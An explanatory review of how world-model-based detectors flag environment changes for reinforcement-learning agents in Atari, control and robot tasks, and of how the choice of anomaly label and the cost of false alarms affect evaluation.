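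RIQN had an advantage in the comparison because Zollicoffer and colleagues tuned its two alarm settings for each group of tests, choosing values from a billionth to a tenth. It was also at a disadvantage because Danesh and Fern designed it for observations of 4 to 28 numbers, and an image has thousands. The KL bound ran about 500 times as fast as RIQN on Atari and about 1,300 times as fast on the control tasks.

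### What the tests measure

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent in each nominal environment until it played well, then changed the environment during an episode without retraining the agent. In Freeway, for example, the cars turn black at step 100. The researchers measured false positive rates in the unchanged environment.

The paper's main text reports 300 test episodes for each change, and an appendix reports 50,000 steps. Both could be true if episodes averaged about 167 steps, but some of the Atari changes don't begin until step 300. In one Boxing test, RIQN's alarm came an average of 509 steps after step 300, so those episodes lasted about 800 steps or more. At that length, 50,000 steps would cover only about 60 episodes. It is therefore unclear how precise the results are.

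The AUC values for the KL method use only the surprise, the left side of the inequality, while the delays and false positive rates measure the complete detector. A high AUC therefore doesn't show that the threshold-free alarm works. In a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, surprise had an AUC of 0.940 when the door was missing, but the bound flagged only 13.6 percent of the changed steps.

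### Results on Atari

The table shows AUC and delay for all twelve Atari changes. Each cell gives the AUC first and then the mean delay in steps.

| Change | Kind | KL bound | Pixel reconstruction | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: black cars | visual-only | ≥0.99 / ≤0.01 | ≥0.99 / 1.84 | ≥0.99 / 2.62 |
| Boxing: boxers swapped visually | visual-only | ≥0.99 / ≤0.01 | 0.915 / 6.30 | 0.380 / 509.3 |
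| Boxing: identical boxers | hides information in a single frame | ≥0.99 / ≤0.01 | 0.862 / 5.4 | 0.401 / 103.1 |
| Freeway: invisible cars | hides information | ≥0.99 / ≤0.01 | ≥0.99 / 2.33 | 0.938 / 2.87 |
| Freeway: frozen cars | dynamics | 0.985 / ≤0.01 | 0.931 / 2.60 | 0.980 / 0.502 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | dynamics | 0.708 / 52.6 | 0.605 / 22.5 | 0.505 / 347.5 |
| Kangaroo: player moved to another floor | dynamics | 0.787 / 9.9 | 0.281 / 85.2 | 0.541 / 166.3 |
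| Kangaroo: no monkeys | dynamics | ≥0.99 / 0.960 | 0.937 / 41.3 | 0.710 / 93.1 |
| Kangaroo: hardest difficulty | dynamics, perhaps also drawing | ≥0.99 / ≤0.01 | ≥0.99 / 42.5 | ≥0.99 / 94.2 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | dynamics | 0.962 / 0.202 | 0.678 / 111.6 | 0.272 / 45.3 |
| Seaquest: increasing gravity | dynamics | 0.949 / 45.8 | 0.882 / 24.1 | 0.390 / 157.3 |
| Seaquest: unlimited oxygen | dynamics | ≥0.99 / ≤0.01 | 0.938 / 3.73 | 0.701 / 16.0 |

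All three methods separated black cars from ordinary ones almost perfectly, and the KL bound flagged the change at practically the same step it occurred. Because the AUC also covers all later steps, surprise must have stayed high after the first black frame. RIQN's delay of 2.62 steps is weaker evidence of detection than it appears, because its false positive rate in Freeway was 0.24, and an alarm that fired at random on 24 percent of steps would come about 3 steps after any given moment.

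In Boxing, the KL bound again reached at least 0.99, but RIQN scored below 0.5, meaning it tended to rate altered frames as less novel than unaltered ones. This may be because RIQN doesn't receive the agent's actions. If the boxers swap appearances, a single frame still looks like a normal frame with the boxers in each other's positions, but a different figure responds to the agent's actions. DreamerV2 does receive them, because its history includes the previous action. Zollicoffer and colleagues also suggest that conditioning on actions makes the world model's scores more informative.

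The KL bound detected invisible cars as easily as black ones, whereas the ensemble in Pong had trouble with heavy pixelation, which removes detail. A detector that uses only the current frame might be unable to distinguish a road with invisible cars from a gap in traffic. DreamerV2's history records where the cars were a moment earlier, so their disappearance produces a large prediction error.

The KL bound scores lowest on two rule changes, the disabled arm and the move to another floor. The way the AUC counts steps may be partly responsible, because it treats every step after the change as changed. A boxer with one arm disabled looks and moves normally until it tries to punch with that arm, and after the kangaroo lands on another floor, the game continues by its ordinary rules. A detector that correctly gives these normal steps low scores therefore gets a lower AUC.

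Rule changes detected with an AUC near 1 usually alter the picture at once. In the frozen-cars edit, the cars also reset their positions, so they jump before they stand still. The monkeys vanish while they are in full view, and Seaquest shows the oxygen supply as a gauge on the screen. The paper describes Kangaroo's difficulty switch only as a change to the hardest setting. However, the KL bound responded at the step of the switch, and the model receives only images and actions, so something on the screen must have changed at that step. RIQN also had an AUC of at least 0.99 for this switch, but its cumulative sum took 94 steps to raise an alarm.

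### False alarms

The KL bound had a false positive rate of at most 1 percent in every environment. The pixel method's rate was at most 4 percent on Atari. RIQN raised false alarms on 17 percent of steps in Boxing, 24 percent in Freeway, 39 percent in Kangaroo and 43 percent in Seaquest. On the control tasks, its rate was at least 5 percent and reached 68 percent for balancing a pole on a cart. An operator could hardly use RIQN as an alarm at these rates, although it sometimes raised one sooner than the KL bound did.

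The paper reports the KL bound's false alarm rate only as 0.01 or lower, but the exact value matters in long episodes. If false alarms are independent across steps, the chance of at least one in the 100 steps before Freeway's cars change is 63 percent at a rate of 0.01 per step and 1 percent at a rate of 0.0001.

### Noise in the control tasks

The researchers also trained agents from images in four DeepMind Control Suite tasks and added Gaussian noise from step 30. The noise had a standard deviation of 5 in the weak setting and 30 in the strong one, or about 2% and 12% of the usual 0 to 255 range. The table gives AUC values for weak noise first, then strong noise.

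| Task | KL bound | Pixel reconstruction | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 0.853 / ≥0.99 | 0.600 / 0.840 | ≥0.99 / 0.923 |
| Running on four legs | 0.839 / ≥0.99 | 0.645 / 0.821 | 0.850 / 0.980 |
| Humanoid standing | 0.755 / ≥0.99 | 0.363 / 0.372 | 0.919 / 0.982 |
| Walking on two legs | 0.573 / 0.911 | 0.407 / 0.546 | 0.883 / 0.986 |

The KL bound detected strong noise well but weak noise much less well, and in the walking task its AUC on weak noise was close to chance. RIQN detected weak noise better in all four tasks. It compares its predictions with the observation number by number, so slight noise on every pixel adds directly to its score. The world model first compresses the image into a code, which may remove weak noise.

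The paper doesn't report how much each level of noise lowered the agents' scores, so the low AUC values don't show whether an alarm was needed.

In later work from the same laboratory, *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) studied noise in more detail. They found that DreamerV3's surprise rose with the strength of the noise in simulated driving and in a set of safety tasks. They used surprise to keep the agent running rather than to call for help. A car with several sensors ignores the readings that cause the most surprise and acts on the rest.

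For an agent with a single camera, the system again uses a threshold. It redraws each image without using earlier ones and rejects the image if the error is 5 standard deviations from the average error in the normal environment. Setting this threshold requires only normal data, although the designer still chooses the number 5. While the system rejects images, the agent acts on the model's predictions. This could work well for glare that lasts a few seconds. But a lasting change, such as black cars, could make the system reject every image, and the predictions would keep drifting away from the real traffic.

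### Does appearance trigger alarms more easily than rules?

The Atari results suggest that the detector notices altered pixels. All four edits to the boxers' or cars' appearance reached an AUC of at least 0.99 with no measurable delay, while changes to the rules ranged from 0.708 to at least 0.99. The control tasks showed a similar pattern. Zollicoffer and colleagues made visible changes by lengthening the walker's thighs and the four-legged robot's shins and enlarging the humanoid's head. Surprise had an average AUC of about 0.95 in these six tests, compared with about 0.77 in ten tests that made the pole heavier or changed friction or damping, none of which alters a still picture. However, a longer thigh also changes how the body moves, so the visible changes gave the detector evidence from both appearance and movement.

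Danesh and Fern found a similar pattern in environments without images. In six of their seven environments, RIQN's AUC was between 0.98 and 1.00 when they corrupted the readings and between 0.78 and 0.84 when they changed the dynamics. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, the AUC was 0.74 for readings and 0.87 for dynamics. A corrupted reading is wrong from the first step, while stronger gravity has to act for a while before the body's position becomes abnormal.

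In the grid world, the order was different. Surprise had an AUC of 0.992 when the agent teleported at random, 0.991 when its movement commands had the opposite effect and 0.939 when the door no longer opened. Of the changes that the paper classes as visual, a missing door scored 0.940 and lava around the goal scored 0.732. Neither is purely visual, because a missing door opens a new path and lava is a new danger. The rule changes in this environment also take effect in a single step, as when an agent turns right after a command to turn left and so contradicts the model's prediction.

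How quickly a change contradicts the model's prediction therefore explains the results better than whether the change affects appearance or rules. Visual edits usually contradict the prediction immediately and on every frame. Weak noise alters every frame only slightly, and the KL bound performed worse on it than on reversed controls.

The evidence on harmless recoloring is especially thin. It comes from one edit to one game, in which every car turns black between one frame and the next. The tables give single values without a spread over training runs, and results reported as "at least 0.99" can't be ranked. Scores might be lower if the cars darkened gradually, if only one car changed, or if the cars were black from the first frame of an episode.

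The type of world model also affects the result. Zollicoffer and colleagues repeated the Freeway tests with IRIS, a world model built on a transformer (the type of network behind most language models), and with Diamond, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They used the pixel method for Diamond because it has no separate code.

| World model | Black cars | Invisible cars | Frozen cars |
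|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | ≥0.99 | ≥0.99 | 0.985 |
| Diamond | 0.977 | 0.978 | 0.988 |
| IRIS | 0.876 | 0.771 | 0.681 |

IRIS detected black cars about 3 steps late and frozen cars about 13 steps late. All three models had false positive rates of at most 0.01.

### Surprise and the policy's confidence

A detector's alarm would be more useful if high surprise meant that the agent no longer knew what to do. Domberg and Schildbach treat a noticeable prediction error as a sign that the policy is too unfamiliar with the observation to act well, because the world model and the policy learn from the same data.

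Zollicoffer and colleagues compared surprise with the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. A Freeway agent that chooses "up" 98 percent of the time, for example, has low entropy. Surprise and entropy were only weakly related throughout training, whether or not the detector flagged a novelty. Zollicoffer and colleagues conclude that the policy alone may not reveal a new situation, which is an argument for using the world model.

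The same result makes the alarm harder to interpret. Low entropy on a surprising frame can mean that the policy handles the frame correctly or that it is confidently wrong. The PPO agent that seems to have kept walking up the screen among black cars could be confidently wrong. Telling the two cases apart requires the agent's score, but the tables in Zollicoffer and colleagues' paper report only detection results.

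Domberg and Schildbach also found that prediction errors are a poor guide to consequences. When they hit a flying drone with a broomstick, the error in the predicted observations rose clearly, but the error in the predicted reward fell slightly because the reward depended on how close the drone was to its next waypoint. They conclude that the method can detect an abnormal situation but can't interpret it without knowledge of the task.

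### The back of the door

An image can also be new to the agent when nothing in the environment has changed. In the grid world, the agent always started on the left side of a wall and went through a door to a goal on the right. It quickly learned that looking back was useless, so the world model hardly ever received an image of the door from the right side. When the researchers started the agent on the right, the detector flagged that view of the door as a novelty.

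In this test, the KL bound was accurate 49 percent of the time, the pixel method 46 percent and RIQN 21 percent. When Zollicoffer and colleagues trained the agent from both sides of the wall, the KL bound's accuracy rose to 91 percent. They consider the original alarm technically correct, because the model hadn't learned that part of its environment, but not what an operator would want.

Better exploration solved the problem in a 6-by-6 grid, where the designers knew which view was missing. In a larger environment, a good policy never visits many of the views, and it visits fewer as it improves. Zollicoffer and colleagues link IRIS's weaker results in Freeway to the same cause, since IRIS's developers had already reported that it sampled some of the game's states too rarely.

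## Should a purely visual change count as an anomaly?

The world-model detector raised its alarm at the exact step when the cars in Freeway turned black. Zollicoffer and colleagues counted this as a success because they had decided beforehand that every frame with black cars was a novelty. An evaluator who considered black cars normal would count the same alarm as a mistake, so the detector's score depends on how the evaluator labels the frames.

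Researchers have labeled anomalies in three ways. Some count any lasting change in what the agent receives or in how its environment behaves. Others count only a change in the meaning of the picture or in the rules behind it. A few count only a change that makes the agent fail.

### Every lasting change

Zollicoffer and colleagues want an alarm for any new kind of observation, because they expect a trained policy to become unreliable after a change and possibly harm someone. They exclude one-off errors, such as a single corrupted frame. They count both black cars and invisible cars as novelties, although only the invisible cars hide information the agent needs.

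Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) reached a similar position in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, which tries to standardize the field's terms. They define a sensory anomaly as a change in the observations that leaves the dynamics the same, and a semantic anomaly as a change in the transition function, so that the same action in the same state has different results. They call detecting either kind generalized out-of-distribution detection.

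Haider and colleagues, who developed the PEDM detector, reserved the term "out-of-distribution" for severe changes to the semantics of a system, in effect to its dynamics. Nasvytis and colleagues objected that this left no name for altered observations, which many earlier tests had used. They also pointed out that both kinds of change can happen at once. In a hailstorm, for example, ice degrades a self-driving car's camera image and makes the road slippery. They thought a good detector should catch both.

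The sensory category is broad enough to include both invisible cars, which make a fully observable problem partially observable, and black cars. We therefore can't tell from the category alone whether the agent can still do its job.

In the same paper, Nasvytis and colleagues tested a small change. They trained agents on observations with random noise. At a random step in each test episode, they made each noise value depend on an earlier one, without making the noise any stronger. They chose this change because a smudge on a robot's lens causes the same error repeatedly, and small persistent errors can strain a machine over time. On the pole-balancing task, their detector DEXTER separated the two kinds of noise with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.93, while PEDM scored between 0.51 and 0.62. The tables report how well the detectors identified the change, but not whether it reduced the agents' reward.

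An operator might object that this label would set off too many alarms, because it sets no lower limit on what counts as a change. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an image classifier tested on progressively brightened photos. Its accuracy fell from 94 percent on the originals to 80, 55 and 38 percent at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. There is no clear brightness at which the photos stop being normal. Guérin and colleagues add that only the training images are indisputably normal, because in a space with one dimension per pixel, even ordinary test images lie outside the region that the training images span.

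The best defense of calling a visual change an anomaly comes from a survey of image classification, a field where most researchers reject the label. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe detecting changes in appearance as controversial, since a good classifier should cope with a new style. But they make an exception for systems that were never meant to transfer, such as game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning. They write that such an agent should refuse to act whenever its input differs from its training data. They extend the exception to some medical and privacy-sensitive uses, where designers want a model to be very conservative.

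The exception fits an Atari agent trained on one version of Freeway, but not control agents trained with random overlays or foreground masks to ignore new backgrounds. Under the survey's broader criterion, which covers both cases, a detector should find inputs to which a model cannot generalize or to which its designers do not want it to generalize. Whether a purely visual change should count as an anomaly therefore depends partly on what the agent is for.

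### Only a change of meaning or rules

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The survey distinguishes two ways new pictures can differ from the training set. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as when the new photos of dogs are blurry. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, such as a dinosaur shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and trucks. Most detection research in this field covers only new classes.

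For years, benchmarks either left out altered pictures of familiar classes, such as blurry dogs, or counted them as anomalies. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argued that counting them as anomalies contradicts the main goal of machine learning, which is to work beyond the training data. Full-spectrum detection includes these pictures in the test and counts them as normal. In one of their benchmarks, a classifier learns to recognize COVID-19 from about 4,900 chest X-rays in one Spanish image bank. Chest X-rays from two other sources count as normal, although they come from different hospitals or machines, while bone X-rays and CT scans count as anomalies. If the detector flagged every scan from a different hospital, the system would be useless outside the place where it was trained.

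*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark with about 40 detection methods, gives two further reasons for this rule. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call an oddly drawn dog unknown. And if the classifier withholds its answer whenever the detector flags an image, needless alarms discard correct answers. On ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUC at recognizing hard new classes once restyled pictures counted as normal. The AUC of the simplest detector, which uses the highest probability the classifier gives to any class, fell from 0.760 to 0.608.

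The same tables give a reason for caution about full-spectrum detection, which rewards a detector for not flagging restyled pictures on the assumption that the classifier can handle new styles. The classifier labeled 76 percent of the normal pictures correctly in the ordinary benchmark, but only 54 percent once the restyled ones were added. It therefore mislabeled almost half of the pictures that the detector was supposed to accept as normal.

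The closest equivalent in reinforcement learning is a definition that Nasvytis and colleagues attribute to Haider and colleagues, which counts only changes in the transition function as anomalies. In the Distracting Control Suite, Stone and colleagues similarly define distractions as variations in the input that are irrelevant to the task. They were not writing about alarms, but if a moving camera is a distraction in this sense, an alarm about it is a false alarm.

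Invisible cars are the hardest case for a label based on dynamics alone. The cars still move by the same rules, so the change would count as normal and an alarm would count as a mistake, even though the agent can no longer tell where the cars are. Image classification has a similar borderline case. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a photo of a dog, brightened almost beyond recognition, is still a photo of a dog. One way to repair the label is to count lost information as a change of meaning. A recoloring is then normal as long as the new image still shows whatever the agent needs to choose its actions.

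It is also hard to say what a picture means without a task. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes a classifier that has learned to tell dogs from vehicles. It may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case it is unclear whether a cat is a new class or an unusual animal. In factory inspection, one of the survey's examples of sensory anomaly detection, the product stays the same and the operator wants to find defects on its surface. Black paint is irrelevant in Freeway only because a car's color has no effect in that game.

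A change in the rules can also be harmless. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) tests an agent that learns from images and controls a simulated body. The agent scored 935 with altered friction and 976 with doubled damping, but only 40 when the torso weighed twice as much and 63 with a changed gear setting. An alarm about the friction would have interrupted an agent that was doing well. The system has extra modules that take over when it classifies a situation as unfamiliar. They stayed off in about 99 percent of cases with changed friction or damping and switched on in 70 percent of cases with the heavier torso, so the detector roughly tracked harm rather than rule changes. Nasvytis and colleagues found that in Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, random disturbances to the true state even tended to raise the agent's reward.

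The repaired label still treats black cars as normal for every agent, including the PPO agent whose score fell about 22 percent because of them. Defenders of the label can reply that this drop is a flaw in the agent, which its designers should fix with better training, rather than an event in the environment that an operator needs to know about. That is reasonable before deployment, but it does little to help an operator who is already running the flawed agent.

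### Only a failure

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested detectors only on the altered versions of a task where the trained agent failed. In Pong, this excluded few versions because the agents failed on almost all of the corrupted ones. The listed procedure includes no score threshold for failure.

Their procedure drops the versions on which the agent succeeds, so raising an alarm on those versions doesn't lower a detector's score. Guérin and colleagues go further and count such alarms as errors. They define a model's scope as the inputs it answers correctly, and a perfect monitor as one that rejects exactly the inputs outside this scope. Rejecting an unusual image that the model handles well makes the system less available, and accepting an ordinary image that the model gets wrong makes it less safe.

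The second kind of error is easy to forget when every test begins with a change to the environment. In the OpenVLA experiment, the robot failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images. A detector that raised no alarm in those episodes would be correct under the other two labels, which treat them as normal, but would have missed 43 failures under the label that Guérin and colleagues propose.

A label based on failure depends on the agent and on how long it has trained. For example, black cars lower the score of PPO trained on raw pixels but not that of PPO trained on binary masks. Guérin and colleagues accept this dependence because a monitor protects one model and should reflect what that model can do. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) proposes a compromise in which whether an input counts as out-of-distribution depends on the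 training setup, including the data, network design and optimizer, but an input doesn't count as normal just because one set of weights handles it. For a game agent, this could mean training several copies and calling a recoloring harmful if most of them fail.

Another objection, from Zollicoffer and colleagues, is that a detector that waits for rewards to fall may react after the damage is done, particularly when rewards are rare. In Freeway, the agent scores only at the top of the screen, so several collisions can happen before the missing points become noticeable. They add that a fall in reward may lead the operator to blame the wrong change.

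This objection applies to using falling rewards as an alarm, but not to using failure to grade detectors. A researcher can let an agent play a thousand test episodes, learn afterwards which changes ruined its score, and then check whether a detector that received only images had fired at the first altered frame. This works only for changes that somebody has already tested. When an unforeseen change occurs in use, the operator cannot yet tell whether it is harmful, even with the detector's output.

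Failure is also harder to define for an agent than for a classifier. A classifier's answer to one picture is right or wrong, but a single step up the screen in Freeway usually can't be judged that way. Agents are scored over whole episodes, and one bad episode may be bad luck. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition that suits agents better than their own, in which a set of inputs is out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user picks. For an agent, the average score over many episodes with the same change would take the place of accuracy.

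Changing the cars to black can be rated harmless, moderate or severe, depending on which agent and baseline the evaluator chooses. Nasvytis and colleagues grade noise as light, medium or strong if it reduces the reward by about 1, 25 or 50 percent. PPO's loss of 22 percent on black cars would be close to medium. But they measured the reward of agents trained in the noise, and a PPO agent trained on black cars from the start lost nothing, so by their method the edit would not even be light. By a third measure the edit looks severe, because PPO lost about 80 percent of its lead over an agent that ignores the screen and always moves up.

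### What existing image detectors respond to

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested which of these labels the detectors for image classifiers follow. They built a test set of 31,807 photos from 637 classes that are missing from ImageNet's usual 1,000 but come from the same source, so the classes were new but the style was familiar. For comparison, they used restyled pictures of familiar classes. They used a separate network to measure how far each picture was from its nearest training image, then compared groups from the two sets at similar distances.

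When restyled pictures and pictures of new classes were equally far from the ordinary ones, the newer detectors picked out the restyled pictures more easily. When the researchers zoomed in on a photo of an ostrich, the classifier still labeled it an ostrich, but the photo's ranking dropped by 38 percent in one detector and 40 percent in another. The detectors responded strongly to changes in appearance even when the network behind them was untrained, with random weights. Yang and colleagues also report that, in several earlier studies, no modern detector predicted the classifier's mistakes better than the simple highest-probability score.

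These detectors therefore tend to match the labeling that counts every change as an anomaly, although most of their developers wanted to find new classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution, but that the common methods test only whether the network's features are atypical or its predictions unconfident, so they also miss new inputs with ordinary features. The evidence comes from still photos and classifiers, so it is only a warning for Freeway. A high AUC on recolored frames may reflect a general sensitivity to style and may be little evidence of how the same detector treats changes in the rules.

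### Four changes under the three labels

The table applies the labels to two Freeway edits that alter the picture, a camera knocked out of place and left there, and the Freeway edit that subtracts a point whenever the chicken gets too close to a car.

| Change | Every lasting change | Change of meaning or rules | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cars | anomaly | normal | depends on the agent and the threshold |
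| Invisible cars | anomaly | normal if only dynamics count, anomaly if lost information counts | anomaly for an agent that relied on seeing the cars |
| Camera knocked out of place | anomaly | normal while the picture still shows what the task requires | anomaly for many agents trained on plain images |
| Penalty for coming close to a car | not covered | normal if only dynamics count, anomaly if the goal counts | anomaly if the penalty lowers the agent's score enough |

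Camera movement is the case where the labels differ most in practice. Stone and colleagues' best agents lost half their score when the camera moved, even though the body stayed easy to see. If only changes of meaning count as anomalies, the camera movement is a distraction and an alarm about it is false, but that alarm would still be very useful to the operator of one of those agents. If the camera swings back after a second, Zollicoffer and colleagues would not call the episode a novelty, because the change did not last.

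The penalty falls outside both of Nasvytis and colleagues' categories. A sensory anomaly alters the observations and a semantic anomaly alters the transition function, but the penalty alters the reward function, which is a separate part of their formal description of a task. Zollicoffer and colleagues' definition leaves it out for the same reason. The penalty also fits neither of the shifts described in image classification. In a covariate shift, the picture changes but the right answer for it stays the same, and in a semantic shift, a new class appears. With the penalty, the picture is the same as in training but the right action for it has changed.

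Only the failure label reliably covers a penalty that doesn't show up in images or actions. Detecting such a penalty requires a monitor that compares rewards with expected rewards, even if its alarm comes late. This is the kind of alarm that Zollicoffer and colleagues rejected.

### One detector with three sets of results

To see how much the label matters, suppose an evaluator runs an agent for 1,000 episodes and records which ones a detector flags.

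| Kind of episode | Episodes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 600 | 6 |
| Harmless recoloring | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful recoloring | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful rule change | 100 | 60 |

Recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. If every lasting change counts as an anomaly, there are 400 anomalies and the detector flags 360 of them, for a recall of 90 percent. It wrongly flags 6 of the 600 nominal episodes, for a false positive rate of 1 percent.

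If only rule changes count as anomalies, the detector catches 60 of 100, a recall of 60 percent. All 300 recolorings then count as normal, so it wrongly flags 306 of 900 normal episodes, or 34 percent. If only failures count as anomalies, it catches 160 of 200, or 80 percent, and wrongly flags 206 of 800 normal episodes, or about 26 percent.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's procedure would give a fourth result. It drops the 200 harmless recolorings, so recall stays at 80 percent and the false positive rate falls back to 1 percent. Guérin and colleagues' stricter version would also count failures in nominal episodes. If the agent had failed in 30 of those 600 episodes and the detector had missed all 30, recall would drop to 160 out of 230, or about 70 percent.

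The label can also reverse a comparison between detectors. A second detector that never responds to color but otherwise flags the same episodes would flag 60 rule changes and 6 nominal episodes.

| Label | Detector that flags recolorings: recall / false positives | Detector that ignores color: recall / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Every lasting change | 90% / 1% | 15% / 1% |
| Meaning or rules | 60% / 34% | 60% / 0.7% |
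| Failure | 80% / 26% | 30% / 0.8% |

The detector that flags recolorings is clearly better in the first row and worse in the second. In the third row, it catches more failures but also raises more needless alarms, so we can't say which detector is better without knowing how bad a missed failure is compared with a needless alarm.

An evaluator can avoid much of this by publishing the first table instead of a single pair of rates, since readers can use its four counts to work out the result under any label. The evaluator would have to measure the agent's score under every change to tell the harmless recolorings from the harmful ones. Zollicoffer and colleagues' detection tables do not include those scores, so their results for black cars can't be converted to the failure label.

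### What a needless request for help costs

Suppose every alarm leads the agent to ask a person for help, each request takes one unit of the person's time, and help always prevents the loss. A harmful change that goes unnoticed does damage equal to L units of that time. In the invented example, the detector that flags recolorings makes 366 requests and misses 40 harmful changes, for a total loss of 366 + 40L. The detector that ignores color makes 66 requests and misses 140 harmful changes, for a total loss of 66 + 140L. The 300 extra requests are worthwhile if 300 is less than 100L, so L must be greater than 3.

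The threshold is 3 because one recoloring in three was harmful. Asking is the better choice whenever p × L is greater than the loss from a request, where p is the chance that the agent will fail. An alarm about a harmless recoloring was therefore not necessarily a mistake. The detector's designer didn't know which recolorings would do harm, and asking about all of them was the better policy if a failure was serious enough. L may be below 3 for a video game and in the thousands for a robot that works among people.

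The example has far more changes than most agents would meet. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 episodes contain a change, in the same proportions as before. The detector flags 99 nominal episodes, 50 harmless recolorings, 25 harmful ones and 15 rule changes. Only 40 of these 189 alarms concern a failure. About two thirds of the needless alarms come from nominal episodes, which count as normal under every label. When changes are rare, an operator gains more from reducing false alarms in the unchanged environment than from making the detector ignore harmless colors.

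This calculation treats episodes as separate events, but a novelty lasts. If the cars turn black halfway through 1,000 episodes, a detector raises the same alarm 500 times, or only once if it can record the operator's answer. An unnoticed harmful change causes a loss in each of those 500 episodes. With a one-in-three chance of harm, a single alarm is worthwhile if the loss per episode exceeds 3/500, or 0.006 units. For lasting changes, this favors an alarm at the first altered frame, whatever the change, as long as the operator can switch it off. After that, the failure label is a better guide to whether to raise more alarms.

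An agent may also have to decide when to ask an expert without having practiced that decision. In Danesh and colleagues' benchmark, the agent has no contact with the expert during training and then meets unfamiliar changes to its environment. Like a detector trained only on normal play, it cannot learn from experience how useful a request is for a given change.

The harm from a request also depends on what happens while the agent waits. A chicken at the edge of the road in Freeway loses only time. A two-legged walker that stops controlling its legs mid-step falls over, and an agent balancing a pole drops it. For these agents, a needless halt can cause the failure the alarm was supposed to prevent, so the alarm has to hand control to something that can act immediately.

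## Can a detector ignore visual changes that do no harm?

In the invented example of 1,000 episodes, one detector flagged every recoloring and the other ignored color. A more useful detector would flag only the recolorings that harm the agent. Designers have tried to build one by including harmless visual changes in the data that define normal, by scoring a description of the image that leaves out irrelevant detail, and by looking for signs that the task is about to fail.

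### Adding harmless changes to the normal data

The effect of the extra data depends on how the detector uses them. Suppose a detector gives ordinary Freeway frames scores of up to 4, frames with black cars up to 7 and frames with invisible cars 5. With a threshold of 4.5, it raises an alarm for both edits. If the designer counts black cars as normal and raises the threshold to 7.5, the detector ignores the black cars but also misses the invisible ones, which are the more dangerous change.

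A detector that stores normal examples and measures the distance to the nearest one can accept a harmless change, such as black cars, without changing its threshold. The black-car frames become a second group of stored examples. But the detector tolerates only frames that resemble one of the groups, so green cars may still trigger an alarm. Detectors based on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, may instead miss unfamiliar inputs. Mittag and colleagues note that such a network sometimes rebuilds these accurately too, and more varied training images could make this more common.

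In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) built a nearest-example detector for a robot arm that reaches for a door handle. They collected 3,700 frames from the robot's wrist camera, some from runs in which a person steered the arm to add variety. A network turns each frame into 2,048 numbers, and the anomaly score is the distance to the closest stored frame. On 467 new frames, 96 of which showed an obstruction or a wrong path, the detector caught 82.3 percent of the anomalies, and 73.8 percent of its alarms were correct.

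These figures imply 79 correct alarms and 28 false ones, so the detector wrongly flagged about 7.5 percent of the 371 normal frames. At 15 frames per second, that would mean about one false alarm per second if every normal frame were as hard as these. Each alarm first makes the robot pause for 4 to 5 seconds. Even so, in the researchers' tests with anomalies present, the robot reached the handle in 15 of 20 trials with the detector and its recovery moves, and in none without them.

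Many of the false alarms came from frames blurred by the robot's own motion. The researchers had included blurred and recolored copies of images in the network's training data, so exposure to a harmless change did not guarantee that the detector would tolerate it. They did not test new lighting or a recolored door.

A designer can also keep the detector unchanged and set its threshold from a wider range of successful runs. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to set a threshold that changes during a task. The designer chooses a limit, such as 5 percent, and the method sets the threshold so that at most about that share of successful runs ever cross it. This guarantee holds only if the new runs come from the same conditions as the runs used to set the threshold.

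In four simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues raised a camera by 10 cm partway through each run, as if someone had bumped it. Detection thresholds set on normal runs still worked well. On a real two-armed robot, they replaced the white and gray towels used in training with a green one in a cleaning task. In a folding task, they started with a crumpled towel and put a blue spatula beside it. With thresholds set on normal runs, most detectors then flagged most runs, including successful ones, and some flagged almost every successful run. These detectors failed with the green towel even though their normal data included towels of two other colors.

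The robot usually failed in the changed scenes, so many of the alarms were correct. Xu and colleagues add that even the successful runs were often slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Their remedy is to set a new threshold from successful runs in the changed scene. But an operator can do this only after noticing the change, and a robot that usually fails provides few successful runs for setting the threshold.

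The result with the raised camera may also look better than it is. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open, than on the images. A detector that makes little use of the camera would ignore harmful camera moves as well as harmless ones.

### Scoring only what matters to the task

A detector could instead score a description of the image that contains only what the task requires. Bisimulation, an idea from computer science, gives an exact test of what may be left out. Two states are equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to equivalent next states. Researchers turn this test into a distance between two states s and t:

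d(s, t) = max over a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · D(s, t, a) ]

Here r is the reward, a is an action, and γ is a number below 1, such as 0.9, that gives later differences less weight. D is the average distance between the next states when they are matched to make this average as small as possible. If the action has only one possible result in each state, D is the distance between those two results.

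Two Freeway images can be identical except that the car ahead of the chicken is yellow in one and black in the other. Every action earns the same reward in both, and the next two images again differ only in the car's color. The distance between the first two images must therefore satisfy d = 0 + 0.9d, so d = 0 and the images count as the same.

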